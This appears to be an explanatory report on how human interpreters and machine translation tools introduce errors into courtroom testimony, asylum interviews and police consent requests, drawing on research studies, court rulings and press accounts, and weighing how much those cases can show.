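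A second accredited interpreter, hired by the accused to check the work, identified more than 200 omissions, additions and mistranslations. The defence said about 100 of them were prejudicial. For example, the first interpreter rendered the witness as saying that the accused grabbed a metal bar and hit one of the children with it, but in the corrected transcript the witness said that he hit the television.

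The defence also argued that the errors together misrepresented the witness. In the original English version she seemed isolated and "completely unaware" of what was going on, while the new version showed that she had some understanding of it. An interpreter could distort testimony this way without making any single mistake as obvious as the one about the television.

Justice Champion refused to strike out the evidence. He ruled that its value far outweighed the risk of prejudice, confusion or delay, and that the court should weigh each error separately. The trial would continue with an amended transcript that restored the omissions and corrected the wrong translations. The jury would be told to disregard any words the interpreter had added. This remedy is the least convincing, since such instructions have had mixed success with mock jurors.

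The figure of two hundred errors is hard to compare with other counts without knowing how much the witness said. An interpreter working for one side made the initial count, although the parties agreed on the replacement translations. The case is better evidence of how such errors are discovered. The accused had a transcript, a reason to doubt it and the means to hire someone to check it.

Many defendants have none of these, and without them errors tend to go unnoticed. *Translated Transcripts From Covert Recordings Used for Evidence in Court* examines a related kind of evidence, English transcripts of Vietnamese recordings that prosecutors used in drug trials in Victoria, Australia. The transcripts contained frequent and significant errors that were hard to detect during a trial without an independent expert fluent in both languages.

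A court may admit evidence even when it knows the interpreter made errors. In *R v Tran* (2009), a judge of the District Court of Queensland dismissed an application to exclude a police interview in which the interpreter had misinterpreted the Vietnamese defendant's words. According to the published case summary, the interpreter failed to act as a "translation machine," a phrase that again reflects the view of the interpreter as a conduit.

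### Why interpreters change what they hear

Some of the changes happen because the work is difficult. A simultaneous interpreter has little attention left for small details. A consecutive interpreter has to hold an answer in memory or in notes, but gets a clear break between turns and a moment to choose the words. Yi and colleagues think this is why the consecutive group did better. One interpreter who worked in simultaneous mode said that features of manner "happened in a split second" and that there was no time to capture them all. When an interpreter can't keep everything, an "um" is easy to drop because the sentence still makes sense without it.

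The same strain may explain why Hale found more hesitations in the English than in the Spanish. Interpreters hesitate when searching for a word, and a juror who doesn't know Spanish often can't tell whether a pause came from the witness or the interpreter.

Berk-Seligson found that professional interpreters overwhelmingly regarded vocabulary as their main linguistic problem and gave little thought to how a speaker's choice of form affects the listener. They seemed completely unaware that small changes could influence judges and jurors. Interpreter training may encourage this, since Yi and colleagues report that it often puts the accuracy of words and content ahead of manner. This explanation is reasonable, but nobody has shown that better training fixes the problem. Yi's experiment couldn't properly test whether it does, and Hale found very little research on the effects of training.

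Interpreters sometimes change testimony because the two languages differ. Mandarin particles often have no English equivalent, so an interpreter who wants to keep the doubt or emphasis in a *ba* has a second or two to find another way to express it. But language differences don't explain every change. The interpreter who turned "You made a report, did you not?" into a neutral question did not have to do so in Spanish.

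Some interpreters change testimony because they want to help. The interpreters in Berk-Seligson's recordings reworded and expanded lawyers' questions so that the witness would understand them. Brennan's sign language interpreters said they replaced words like "assume" because those words were too difficult for deaf witnesses, even though British Sign Language has equivalents. Hale suspects that some interpreters dropped tags to save the court's time. None of them was trying to slant the evidence, and each probably thought the change was good service.

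The people around interpreters often encourage them to change testimony. Hale and Luzardo interviewed 685 speakers of Arabic, Spanish and Vietnamese in Australia, and only 43% saw interpreters as independent professionals. The rest thought of them as compatriots, helpers or social workers. In England and Wales, Fowler found that magistrates wanted interpreters to be impartial but also expected them to have a "warm" and "helping" relationship with defendants. An interpreter who tidies up a frightened defendant's answer is not being impartial, but is arguably giving the kind of help those magistrates expected.

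Poor working conditions make all of this worse. In *Lost in translation?* (2026), a University of New South Wales article about the Victorian case, Hale says that courts and other services sometimes use untrained people, and that bad conditions can lower the quality of even very experienced interpreters' work. She adds that telephone interpreting is often seen as cheaper, but that communication is much harder without visual cues.

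## How do interpreting errors damage asylum claims?

Interpreting errors damage asylum claims mainly by creating contradictions. Applicants tell the same story several times over months or years, often through a different interpreter each time, and officials compare the English versions. If an interpreter gets a date wrong in one version, the applicant appears to have changed the story. Case reports show that this happens, but nobody seems to have measured how often.

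### Why asylum cases are so exposed

To get asylum, a person has to show a well-founded fear of persecution for a reason such as race, religion or political opinion. Becker points out in *Deportation by Language* (2026) that asylum seekers often have only their own word as evidence. If an interpreter renders their testimony poorly, the asylum officer may have nothing else to go on, whereas a criminal court that gets a poor rendition of one witness may still have other witnesses, fingerprints or a video.

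An official or judge, not a jury, decides whether to believe the applicant and usually has to explain a refusal. Two dates that don't match are probably easier to cite in a written explanation than a vague bad impression.

Officials record an applicant's account more than once. In the UK, as Richardson explains in *Interpreters in UK Asylum Appeals* (2025), a short screening interview collects basic facts and a longer "substantive" interview covers the reasons for the claim. If the Home Office, the interior ministry, refuses the claim, the applicant can appeal to a tribunal. Different bodies supply the interpreters, so applicants are likely to get a new one at each stage. Even excellent interpreters can choose different English words for the same answer, and the difference may look like an inconsistency. The gaps between tellings are also long. Durdiyeva's study for the legal charity Public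 Law Project, *Cultural, linguistic and procedural barriers to access to justice* (2026), gives an average wait of 63 weeks in the immigration and asylum tribunals.

Many applicants would struggle to give a coherent account even in their own language. Benton (2020), in *Speak Anglish*, notes that people who have lived through persecution often can't tell their story in order, and that interpreting errors add to gaps in memory. An adjudicator who sees a discrepancy can't easily tell whether it came from trauma, the interpreter or a lie.

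The least qualified interpreters also tend to work in languages that refugees speak. Richardson reports that the Ministry of Justice requires interpreters in asylum appeals to have a degree-level qualification and 100 hours of experience for 46 "core" languages, but only 50 hours and no qualification for 152 "rare" ones. The rare languages include Tigrinya, Amharic and Oromo, which people fleeing Eritrea and Ethiopia speak. Interpreters who share a language with the applicant may still not understand them. One interpreter told Durdiyeva that the Home Office had called her urgently in the middle of an interview because its own interpreter didn't understand the applicant's dialect.

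### Why small differences count

An *adverse credibility finding* is a decision-maker's conclusion that an applicant or witness should not be believed. In the United States, the REAL ID Act of 2005 set out what can support such a finding. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality*, a judge may consider an applicant's demeanour, candour and responsiveness, and whether the account is plausible. The judge may also compare the applicant's written and oral statements, "whenever made and whether or not under oath," with each other and with the other evidence. A remark at a first interview can therefore count against the applicant's testimony at a hearing years later.

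Before the Act, some courts allowed only inconsistencies at the heart of a claim to support an adverse finding. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Jabri v. Holder* that the Act replaced this rule for applications filed on or after May 11, 2005. Any inconsistency that bears on truthfulness can now count, however marginal the subject. The Third Circuit described the case of an applicant called Ahmmed, in which the immigration judge relied on five inconsistencies and two omissions. None directly concerned the three political attacks on which Ahmmed based his claim, although many related to other central parts of it.

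The differences can be very small. In a case that reached the Eleventh Circuit (2023), a Cuban applicant had listed ten countries on his route to the United States and later testified to "about 11 or 12." The immigration judge counted this as one of two inconsistencies. The other was whether the man had passed a kidney stone on the day the police beat him or several days later. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, upheld the adverse finding on those two points. "About 11 or 12" barely contradicts ten, but an interpreter who dropped the "about" would have made the difference look worse.

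Under the statute, judges must consider all the circumstances, including those in which the applicant made each statement. A judge can therefore discount an answer given through a struggling interpreter, but only if the judge knows, or at least suspects, that the interpreter was struggling.

Manner of speech also matters under these rules. Casemine's *Deference to Demeanor Findings and Totality Standard in Credibility Determinations* reports that in *Bi-Tong v. Bondi*, a judge held an applicant's long pauses and hesitations under cross-examination against him. The judge was also suspicious because the applicant's earlier answers matched his previous statements almost word for word. An interpreter could create either problem by hesitating over a difficult word or by using the same stock phrases for varied answers.

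Paragraph 339L of the UK Immigration Rules excuses applicants from documenting part of their account if, among other conditions, the account is coherent and plausible and they are generally credible. Applicants without documents rely most on this exception, and they can lose it if they appear to contradict themselves.

### How one word becomes a refusal

Suppose an applicant tells her first interviewer, in her own language, "I think the soldiers came around the end of March." The error could then pass through the case like this:

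1. The interpreter says, "The soldiers came on March 31."
2. The interviewer writes down March 31. The notes are in English, so "I think" and "around" have disappeared from the file.
3. Months later, a second interpreter helps the applicant and her lawyer prepare a statement. She now says that the soldiers came in late March or early April.
4. At the hearing, the government's representative asks why she has changed the date. She replies, through a third interpreter, that she never gave an exact one. With March 31 in the notes, this sounds like an excuse.
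5. The judge finds her inconsistent and disbelieves her account of the raid. Because the claim rests on her word, it fails.

The second and third interpreters did nothing wrong in this example. The first made a change that many people would regard as tidying up.

Richardson describes a real case in which a pronoun caused similar trouble. At a Home Office interview, an applicant said he had left a receipt inside a bag. The interpreter switched from "I" to reported speech and said, "he said he put the receipt in the bag," which made it unclear whether the applicant or another man had put it there. The question mattered to the applicant's credibility, and the first judge rejected his explanation that the interpreter had made a mistake.

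The man's solicitors obtained the audio of the interview and hired another interpreter, who transcribed the questions, the answers and the first interpreter's version of each. The appeal judge accepted that the record was wrong. This is an unusually clear example of an interpreter creating an inconsistency, and it came to light only because there was a recording and someone to check it. The man did not get asylum at that point, but his case went back to the first tribunal for a fresh decision.

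Interpreters can also harm a claim by leaving out detail. In *Liu v. Barr* (2020), quoted by the legal research company Alexi, an applicant testified that guards had beaten her three times a day throughout her detention. At her earlier asylum interview, she had mentioned only a beating when she was first detained. The Second Circuit held that this discrepancy alone was enough to support an adverse finding. An interpreter who shortened "they beat me, every day they beat me" to "they beat me" would create the same kind of discrepancy.

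Interpreting errors made outside the asylum interview can also damage a claim. Durdiyeva describes a man who said he had been shot in the shoulder. A judge doubted him because his doctor's notes recorded only a "traumatic injury," and rejected his explanation that language barriers had made the notes inaccurate. The Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the first tribunal, later set aside the whole decision because of the judge's approach to credibility and expert evidence.

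### Why appeals rarely repair the damage

An interpreter's mistake can be hard to correct on appeal because the Upper Tribunal doesn't hear the whole case again. It looks only at whether the first judge made a legal error, according to the charity Right to Remain's guide to the process.

Durdiyeva analysed a random sample of 271 of the 4,080 decisions that the Upper Tribunal issued between December 31, 2023 and December 31, 2025. She also observed six hearings and interviewed three legal representatives, three interpreters and an intermediary, someone who helps vulnerable people communicate during proceedings.

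Applicants in these decisions sometimes won. In one case, a man had written that a young woman he was seeing had been "beaten" by her mother, and the first judge drew an adverse inference. The Upper Tribunal judge noted that the word did not necessarily mean a serious assault, and held that a nuance lost in interpreting should not count against the man's credibility.

Other applicants failed even when their complaints about interpreting were plausible. One argued that language barriers had caused the discrepancies between his interviews. The Upper Tribunal judge didn't reject this, but found that the discrepancies made no material difference to the rest of the first judge's reasoning. In another case, the applicant's lawyer had not asked about the suspected error at the original hearing, so the applicant could not later complain of unfairness.

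Applicants may also have confirmed that they understood the interpreter, which can weaken a later complaint. A young man whose age was in dispute said that the interpreter at his age assessment hadn't understood Sudanese Arabic, and had wrongly said that his whole family lived in one tent. He had signed a form confirming that he understood the interpreter, but said he hadn't known he could complain. The judge dismissed the complaint as lacking substance. In another case, the judge was more sceptical of such an assurance. The first tribunal had relied on an illiterate man's statement that he was happy with his interpreter, but he spoke no English, so he could hardly have known whether the interpreter's English was accurate.

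Complaining early doesn't guarantee an answer either. Richardson describes a Libyan case in which the applicant objected to the interpreting during his Home Office interview. The tribunal directed the Home Office at least nine times to respond to the allegation. Nobody from the Home Office attended on the hearing date, and the hearing could not go ahead because the tribunal had booked an interpreter who did not speak Libyan Arabic.

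American appeals courts defer heavily to the original decision-maker. Under the usual test, which the Tenth Circuit stated in 2016, a credibility finding stands unless any reasonable adjudicator would have to reach the opposite conclusion. Judges may therefore have to uphold a finding they disagree with, and an applicant who discredits one alleged inconsistency may still lose on the others. In the Ninth Circuit's *Kalulu v. Bondi* (2025), the majority upheld an adverse credibility finding based on four inconsistencies and the applicant's demeanour. Judge Sanchez dissented on that point because significant errors lay behind most of the agency's credibility findings. The court sent the case back only for proper consideration of the applicant's documents.

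An applicant can instead argue that bad interpreting made the hearing unfair. Benton notes that this requires proof of *prejudice*, meaning harm to the outcome, whereas a criminal court may overturn a conviction without it. Under the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Perez-Lastor v. INS* (2000), applicants must show that a better translation would probably have made a difference. As evidence of incompetent interpreting, they can point to specific mistranslated words, answers that don't fit the questions, or their own complaints at the hearing that they didn't understand. In *Moousaelian v. INS* (2003), the Ninth Circuit found "significant circumstantial evidence of incompetent translation" in the record of an Armenian-language hearing.

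Fluent but inaccurate interpreting is particularly hard to challenge this way. A clumsy interpreter leaves nonsensical answers in the transcript, but a fluent one who turns "around the end of March" into "March 31" leaves a sensible answer, and the applicant may not know that anything went wrong.

Courts have been more willing to help when the interpreting failed badly. *U.S. Asylum Policy* (Wright, 2025) describes *Augustin v. Sava* (1984), in which an interpreter said a Haitian man was fleeing a "disease" when he was describing political persecution. The Second Circuit ordered a new hearing. Three years later, in *Matter of Tomas*, the Board of Immigration Appeals reversed a decision against Indigenous Guatemalans who had to use a Spanish interpreter they couldn't understand.

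### What researchers have counted

Durdiyeva's study could not measure how often interpreting errors occur, because she read published decisions without the case files or recordings and did not interview applicants, judges or Home Office staff. Appeals also reach the Upper Tribunal only with permission, so the decisions are not typical of asylum cases.

In a random sample of 30 Upper Tribunal decisions from 2021 to 2024, Richardson found 34 references to interpreters or translation. She judged that two concerned a problem at the centre of the appeal and 13 concerned something that substantially affected the case. Another 18 were procedural, mostly notes that an interpreter was present, and one was negligible.

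Richardson's study does not show that interpreters damage nearly half of asylum appeals, because she sampled only decisions that mentioned interpreting and her "substantial" category was broad. The category included a decision in which the judge treated a woman's use of an Amharic interpreter as a sign that she was more comfortable in Amharic than in English. Richardson also did all the coding herself, and when she repeated it, her results differed from the first round in eight places.

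The best measured evidence of interpreting errors comes from interviews with Russian-speaking minors in Sweden. *Mediated communication with minors in asylum-seeking hearings* (Keselman, Cederborg and colleagues, 2008) examined 26 interviews involving ten caseworkers and 17 interpreters, and found that the interpreters often rendered utterances inaccurately. Of these errors, almost half altered the content and a third changed the type of question.

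The same group reached a milder conclusion about the young people's answers in *Asylum-seeking minors in interpreter-mediated interviews* (Keselman, Cederborg and colleagues, 2010), reporting that interpreters had rendered most of them accurately but that the mistakes could still seriously affect fact-finding. That seems right, because if officials treat any mismatch as a sign of dishonesty, a single error can ruin a case even when the interpreter renders every other answer accurately.

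*Restricting participation*, a doctoral thesis on these Swedish hearings, reports that some interpreters also held side conversations in which they tried to exclude or discredit what the children said, often with the caseworker's tacit approval. Richardson cites work by Maryns in Belgium and Pöllabauer in Austria on how interpreters shape asylum accounts, but that work is better known for close analysis of particular exchanges than for error rates.

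Practitioners describe the problem vividly, but the evidence comes from very few sources. In May 2026 the Refugee Law Initiative, a research centre at the University of London, published a blog post by Shehadeh, a secondary-school student in Manchester who had gathered accounts from two immigration practitioners, a professional interpreter and a professional standards body. One practitioner described a person who gave the same account at two hearings, with only the interpreter changed, and seemed coherent at one and inconsistent at the other.

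The interpreter told Shehadeh that time pressure forces interpreters to omit and edit, and to put fluency ahead of precision. This fits what courtroom interpreters have told researchers. Shehadeh's claim that asylum interpreters need no qualification is too broad, because the Ministry of Justice requires one for core languages at appeals.

### Telephones, relays and missing languages

In *The Language of Record*, Everett (2023) notes that American immigration courts don't require interpreters to be certified and often interpret only part of a hearing. At a hearing she observed in Hartford in December 2021, the government's lawyer asked for a postponement and explained why. The interpreter conveyed none of this to the applicant, who learned the reason only because their own lawyer spoke Spanish. An applicant who can't follow what others say about the case has little chance to correct a mistake.

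Everett also criticises the Justice Department for replacing in-person interpreters with interpreters on the telephone or by video. Remote interpreters lose visual cues, as Hale warned, and poor equipment can make words inaudible and alter the tone of a voice. These are good reasons to expect more errors, but nobody appears to have compared the error rates of telephone and in-person interpreting in real immigration hearings.

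When no interpreter knows both English and the applicant's language, an office may need *relay interpreting*, which passes each answer through a third language. Capital & Main's *Government Fails to Provide Adequate Interpreter for Deaf Ukrainian Asylum Seeker* describes a woman who needed one interpreter between Russian Sign Language and American Sign Language, and another between American Sign Language and spoken English. The Los Angeles asylum office was not prepared for this at her first visit.

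In a relay, where two interpreters translate in sequence, either one can drop an applicant's hedges, and the second can't restore what the first omitted. If each interpreter kept 90% of the hedges, and their omissions were independent, 81% would remain.

Speakers of Indigenous languages from Latin America often face these problems at their worst. Becker used immigration court data from 2000 to mid-2025 to compare how often speakers of different languages lost their asylum cases:

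| Recorded language | Cases lost |
|---|---|
| Q'eqchi' | 87% |
| K'anjob'al | 86% |
| K'iche' | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% |
| All asylum seekers | 58% |
| Mam | 50% |

These denial rates can't show how much interpreters contributed, because applicants also differ in their claims, their access to lawyers and the courts that hear them. The court can matter a lot for speakers of Mam, a Mayan language like the other three. Many live in Oakland, California, and their cases go to the San Francisco court, which denied 19% of asylum claims in 2023, compared with 48% nationally.

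There appear to be no published error counts for asylum interviews in any of these Mayan languages, or in Tigrinya, Amharic or Oromo. Even the number of Mayan-language speakers is uncertain, because officials probably record many of them as Spanish speakers. Studies of interpreting may therefore miss the errors in their cases. Becker describes Victor Garcia Garcia, a K'iche' speaker from Guatemala whose 2007 deportation hearing had only a Spanish interpreter. He didn't ask for asylum, and the government deported him. The First Circuit later wrote that he would apparently have succeeded if he had applied.

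## Where has machine translation been used in these cases, and what went wrong?

Some officials, lawyers and applicants use translation software when they can't get an interpreter. The evidence is strongest for police stops, because judges have examined what happened and explained their conclusions. There appears to be no confirmed case of software interpreting testimony in a live hearing, so the evidence is weakest there.

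| Use | Where it has happened | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Translating an applicant's written statement | Asylum claims in the United States; official advice to use it in Britain | Translators' accounts; a British minister's letter |
| Vetting documents or social media | U.S. screening of refugees | Press reports of instructions to officers |
| Talking to someone in custody | U.S. traffic stops and immigration detention | Court rulings; one detainee's account |
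| Interpreting a live hearing | No confirmed case | One disputed account from San Francisco |

### Written statements

If software gets a detail wrong in an applicant's written statement, the truthful answers that the applicant later gives aloud will contradict it.

The best-known example comes from Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023). In 2020, Uma Mirkhail, who works with Respond Crisis Translation, a coalition of translators who help migrants and asylum seekers, was helping a Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan. A U.S. judge had denied the woman's claim because of a discrepancy in her account. She had told interviewers that she went through a particular event alone, but her written statement seemed to place other people there with her. Mirkhail reviewed the documents and found that an automated translation tool had changed "I" to "we."

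The sentence is equally good English with "we" or "I," so a judge who read only the English had no reason to suspect the software. Someone who knew both languages found the mistake by going back to the original, as happened with the misplaced receipt in the British appeal.

Rest of World did not name the tool or report who had used it. The user could have been a contractor, a lawyer, a volunteer or the woman herself. Above the Law, a legal news site, later retold the story as an example of the U.S. government using AI to translate asylum requests, which Rest of World had not reported. The date is also uncertain. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* mentions at least one Afghan refugee who lost a claim "in the past year." This may be a different case or a looser account of the same one.

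The same group is the source of the "mi jefe" case. A woman seeking asylum from domestic violence described abuse by *mi jefe*, which literally means "my boss" but can also colloquially mean "my father". According to Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions*, software translated the phrase as "my boss" and the woman was at first unsuccessful. Futurism's *Language Barrier* traces the story to Ariel Koren, the group's founder, who told it to The Guardian. The mistake mattered because abuse by an employer looks like a different kind of claim from violence at home. A human interpreter could make the same mistake, but could also have asked the woman whom she meant if something seemed odd.

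Translation tools have trouble with family words in other languages too. Muhammed Yaseen, who works on Afghan languages for the group, told Rest of World that the tools he tested couldn't translate the terms for some relatives in Dari dialects. They also failed on military ranks, which can be vital to the claims of Afghan soldiers who fought alongside American forces.

In September 2023, Context, a news site run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reported that translation apps had turned names into months, got time frames wrong and mixed up pronouns. Context gave no example of a name that became a month, but it could easily happen in Spanish, where *Julio* is both a common first name and the word for July. A sentence about Julio's arrest could become one about an arrest in July, and the applicant would then have to explain a date they never gave.

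Context gave a fuller account of a Brazilian man it called Carlos, who spent six months in immigration detention in California. He speaks Brazilian Portuguese and can't read or write. To fill in his asylum papers, he spoke into a tablet's voice recorder, and an app translated the recording. Samara Zuza, the translator who later helped him, said the form sent to the court had the wrong names for his city and state and some reversed sentences. She thinks these mistakes are why his first attempts to get released failed. He got out in May 2020, after the two began working together. His case is unusual because both he and Zuza described the errors.

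The British government suggested that asylum applicants use translation software. The Home Office's *Asylum* (2023), a written answer to Parliament, said that 12,000 people from Afghanistan, Eritrea, Syria, Yemen and Libya would receive a questionnaire so that officials could decide their claims faster. Slator's *UK Home Home Asylum Interpreting Services* reports that the questionnaire had more than 50 questions, and that applicants had 20 days to answer in English or risk having their claims treated as withdrawn. When critics objected, the immigration minister, Jenrick (2023), replied that people who couldn't read or write English could get help from charities, friends, family or "online translation tools."

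Jenrick's letter also quoted the questionnaire's assurance that answers didn't have to be perfect, because officials could ask for more information or invite the applicant to an interview. Officials would also generally grant extra time. The five nationalities had high acceptance rates, so many of these applicants probably had little to lose from a clumsy answer. But if an applicant was interviewed, an official could compare two accounts, one of them possibly written by software. There seems to be no published count of the people who used such tools or of the resulting errors.

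### Vetting documents and social media

Applicants at least know that they have submitted a written statement, but if an officer puts their old social media posts through a translation tool, they may never see the English version.

The main evidence for this practice is a 2019 ProPublica report. Rest of World says the report showed that USCIS told officers to use Google Translate to vet the accounts of asylum applicants, while Context says the instruction applied to refugee applications. Refugees apply from abroad under a separate programme, so it isn't clear how much the practice affected people already in the United States.

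None of these reports identifies an applicant harmed by a mistranslated post. The nearest example is a 2017 criminal case retold in The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026). A Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer, with the Arabic for "good morning." Facebook's software translated the greeting into Hebrew as "attack them." Israeli police arrested the man and questioned him for several hours. Reportedly, no Arabic-speaking officer checked the post before the arrest. People had used bulldozers in earlier attacks, so the translation fitted what the police already feared. An officer screening an applicant for security risks could easily make the same mistake.

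Rest of World also found that LanguageLine, TransPerfect and Lionbridge, three large translation companies, had contracts with U.S. immigration agencies and advertised machine translation among their services. The contracts alone don't show whether the agencies bought machine translation from them. The Department of Justice and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) didn't answer Context's questions on the subject.

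### Police stops and detention

Police in the United States can search a car without a warrant if the driver consents, but prosecutors have to prove that the consent was clear and voluntary. When an officer asks for consent through translation software, a court has to decide what the driver understood.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas gave the most detailed account of how this can go wrong in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018). On September 21, 2017, state trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora for driving with a suspended registration. Cruz-Zamora spoke very limited English and Wolting spoke no Spanish, so Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen. Wolting testified that he typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car," pointed to his eyes and then to the car, and got the answer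 "yeah, yeah, go." He found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

Google Translate translated "Can I search the car" as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* The verb *buscar* usually means to look for something, and the program translated the Spanish sentence back into English as "Can I find the car." An interpreter who testified said the translation was literally correct but wasn't the question the trooper meant to ask.

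By one interpreter's count, Cruz-Zamora also said nine times during the stop that he didn't understand. Just before he said "yes," he remarked in Spanish that something was in front of the car "because I'm going to look for it," so he may have read *buscar* in its usual sense. Nobody can be sure, because the patrol car's camera recorded only what the two men said, and there was no record of what Wolting typed or what appeared on the screen. The court couldn't tell which question the "yes" answered. It ruled that the government had not proved consent and excluded the drugs from evidence.

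The government also argued that Wolting had relied on Google Translate in good faith. It said that someone who doesn't speak Spanish can't check a live interpreter's accuracy either, which is a fair point given how often human interpreters alter questions. The court answered that an officer might reasonably use the program to ask for a name or a destination, but not for consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when he had more reliable ways to get a translation.

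A year earlier, another federal court had reached the opposite result in a Texas case, *United States v. Salas Antuna*. An officer had used Google Translate to look up how to ask for consent, then said "Puedo buscar" while pointing at his eyes and the car. The judge accepted that the wording was imprecise but held that the officer had reasonably relied on it. The Kansas court distinguished the case because the Texas officer had asked in English first, and the driver had responded by opening the trunk.

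In a 2021 Pennsylvania case, *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza*, the software used a different verb, *registrar*. This is the ordinary Spanish word for what police do when they search a car, so it may well have been a better translation than the one in Kansas. But the government offered no evidence of what the word meant, and the court refused to assume that the translation was accurate. The transcript also suggested that the software had turned the officer's question into a statement that he would like to search, which the court considered more coercive. The court agreed with the driver that the consent was not valid, but upheld the search under a separate rule for vehicles. Extracts from the ruling appear in a legal blog post, *Google Translate is not constitutionally sufficient to attempt to get consent*.

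Some errors are much easier to spot. The Professional Interpreter describes a 2018 stop in which a Pennsylvania trooper and a driver, Vismani Canales Carmenates, passed a phone back and forth and spoke into Google Translate. The program left some of the driver's long answers untranslated and turned part of another into "see a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat." The trooper had professionally translated consent forms in his car but didn't use them. In 2021, the state's Superior Court upheld the decision to exclude evidence from the stop.

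In all these cases the prosecution had to prove consent, so doubts about the translation tended to help the defendant. But asylum applicants have to prove their own claims. If one had answered an asylum officer through the same laptop, with the same missing record, those doubts would probably have counted against them.

Much less evidence exists about what happens inside immigration detention. Carlos said that for months he couldn't communicate with officials or even with other detainees. According to *Machine Translation at the Border*, a summary of The Guardian's reporting, the Department of Homeland Security has promised human translators to asylum seekers who speak little English, but doesn't always provide them. A translation mistake made in detention may never come to a court's attention, especially if nobody recorded the conversation.

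### The disputed hearing in San Francisco

The closest recent example of machine interpreting in a hearing is from October 2025. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reported on a young Chinese man in the city's immigration court whose lawyer appeared by video. The government wanted to dismiss his case, a sign that ICE agents would try to arrest him. None of the volunteer lawyers in the courtroom spoke Mandarin. One of them, helped by a court observer who spoke a little, used Google Translate to get his emergency contacts and other details for a petition against his arrest. The judge told him through "a virtual interpreter" that ICE would detain him.

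Respond Crisis Translation's *Unlawful arrest of Chinese asylum seeker forced to rely on Google Translate* gives a different version, in which there was no interpreter and the judge himself used machine translation to announce the arrest. The group cites Mission Local as its source, so its version is not independent evidence. "Virtual interpreter" most likely means a person on a telephone or video link, which immigration courts commonly use. Mission Local's report therefore supports the claim that volunteers used machine translation in the courtroom, but not that the judge did.

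The stronger version may have spread. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, mentions people who learned of "life-altering decisions" in court through machine translation, without identifying the cases. It also repeats the Afghan woman's story.

### How much weight the cases can bear

These cases are good evidence of how the harm happens. A tool can produce a plausible sentence with the wrong pronoun or the wrong sense of a verb, and people who know only one of the languages may act on it. The evidence from the police cases is more reliable than the asylum stories because both sides could question witnesses and the judges explained their findings. The "I" and "mi jefe" cases have no published ruling or original text to check, only accounts from people who worked with the applicants.

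These examples can't show how often machine translation harms a claim. Respond Crisis Translation had translated more than 13,000 asylum applications by September 2023, and Koren told Context that the group had "countless examples" of such errors. But applicants whose machine-translated statements caused no trouble have little reason to contact the group.

A 40% figure that appears in press coverage doesn't solve this problem. Koren told Context that one of the group's translators estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. Yaseen told Rest of World that if people relied on machines, he would expect at least 40% of decisions on refugees' asylum applications to be incorrect. Because the first figure is a translator's estimate and the second is a prediction, it would be wrong to quote either as an error rate.

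The cases also don't show that a human interpreter would have done better, although that seems likely for the worst of them. Human interpreters swap pronouns and alter questions too. Only controlled tests, in which a human and a machine interpret the same speech, can compare them fairly.

Most of the cases are also old. They involve software from 2023 or before, and language models have improved a great deal since. Even in The Professional Interpreter's list, published in October 2026, the three police cases began in 2017 and 2018. The lack of newer examples may mean that the tools now make fewer serious mistakes. It could also mean that the mistakes have become harder to notice, since an error like "we" is much easier to miss than the bear and the suitcase.

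### Why agencies turn to machines

Courts and agencies mostly cite a shortage of interpreters to explain their interest in translation software. Demand for interpreters is large. The U.S. Government Accountability Office's *Immigration Courts* (2026) counted nearly 6 million immigration hearings between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. About 5.7 million were for people who didn't speak English, and they spoke almost 600 languages between them.

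Remote hearings add to the pressure. GAO found that the courts' video system can't carry simultaneous interpreting while making the required recording, so everyone has to stop and wait for the interpreter. Officials and others told GAO that such hearings can take two or three times as long. Yi and colleagues found that this slower mode preserves a witness's manner better, but a court with a long backlog may care more about saving time.

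Local courts struggle to recruit and keep interpreters. *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice* (Austin, 2026) reports that fewer than 30 full-time interpreters cover all of Cook County, which includes Chicago. Low pay, stress and the psychological toll of the work make the jobs hard to fill. *S.F. court interpreters set to walk out today over ‘unfair labor practices’* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026) reports that interpreters in Northern California objected to earning far less than their federal counterparts and to the poor quality of remote interpreting. These problems suggest that the shortage is partly due to what courts are willing to pay.

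People who speak rarer languages may wait longest for an interpreter. Becker opens with a scenario in which border officials press a K'iche' speaker to go ahead in Spanish. The woman insists on a K'iche' interpreter and stays in detention for many months until the government finds one. Someone in that position might reasonably prefer mediocre machine translation now to waiting that long for a good interpreter.

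Applicants may also have to pay for translation and interpreting themselves. According to Mission Local, people in the San Francisco area pay about $20 to $50 a page for certified translation and about $250 an hour for an interpreter at an in-person meeting. Some who can't afford it submit documents in their own language and risk a delay or dismissal. Everett notes that applicants who come to an asylum interview without an interpreter may cause a delay that leads to them being denied a work permit. A free translation app is an obvious alternative for people who can't afford these services.

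But machine translation is likely to be least reliable in some of the languages where interpreters are hardest to find, which weakens the shortage as an argument for using it. Developers train translation models on digitised text, which is plentiful in English and some other major languages but scarce in many that refugees speak. Rest of World reported in 2023 that tools for Pashto lagged behind those for English and Mandarin. Spanish is probably the easiest language to automate, but American courts have more interpreters for it than for any other language.

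Agencies also want to save money. Koren told Context that contractors and large aid organisations had "an immense amount of incentive to cut costs." The U.S. government has since been open about this motive.

### What the authorities permit

In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States and revoked an earlier order on language access. On July 14 the Attorney General issued *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), a memorandum to all federal agencies. Under the heading "Use Technology to Save Costs," it encourages agencies to follow the U.S. Department of Justice's approach of "considering responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" to communicate with people who have limited English.

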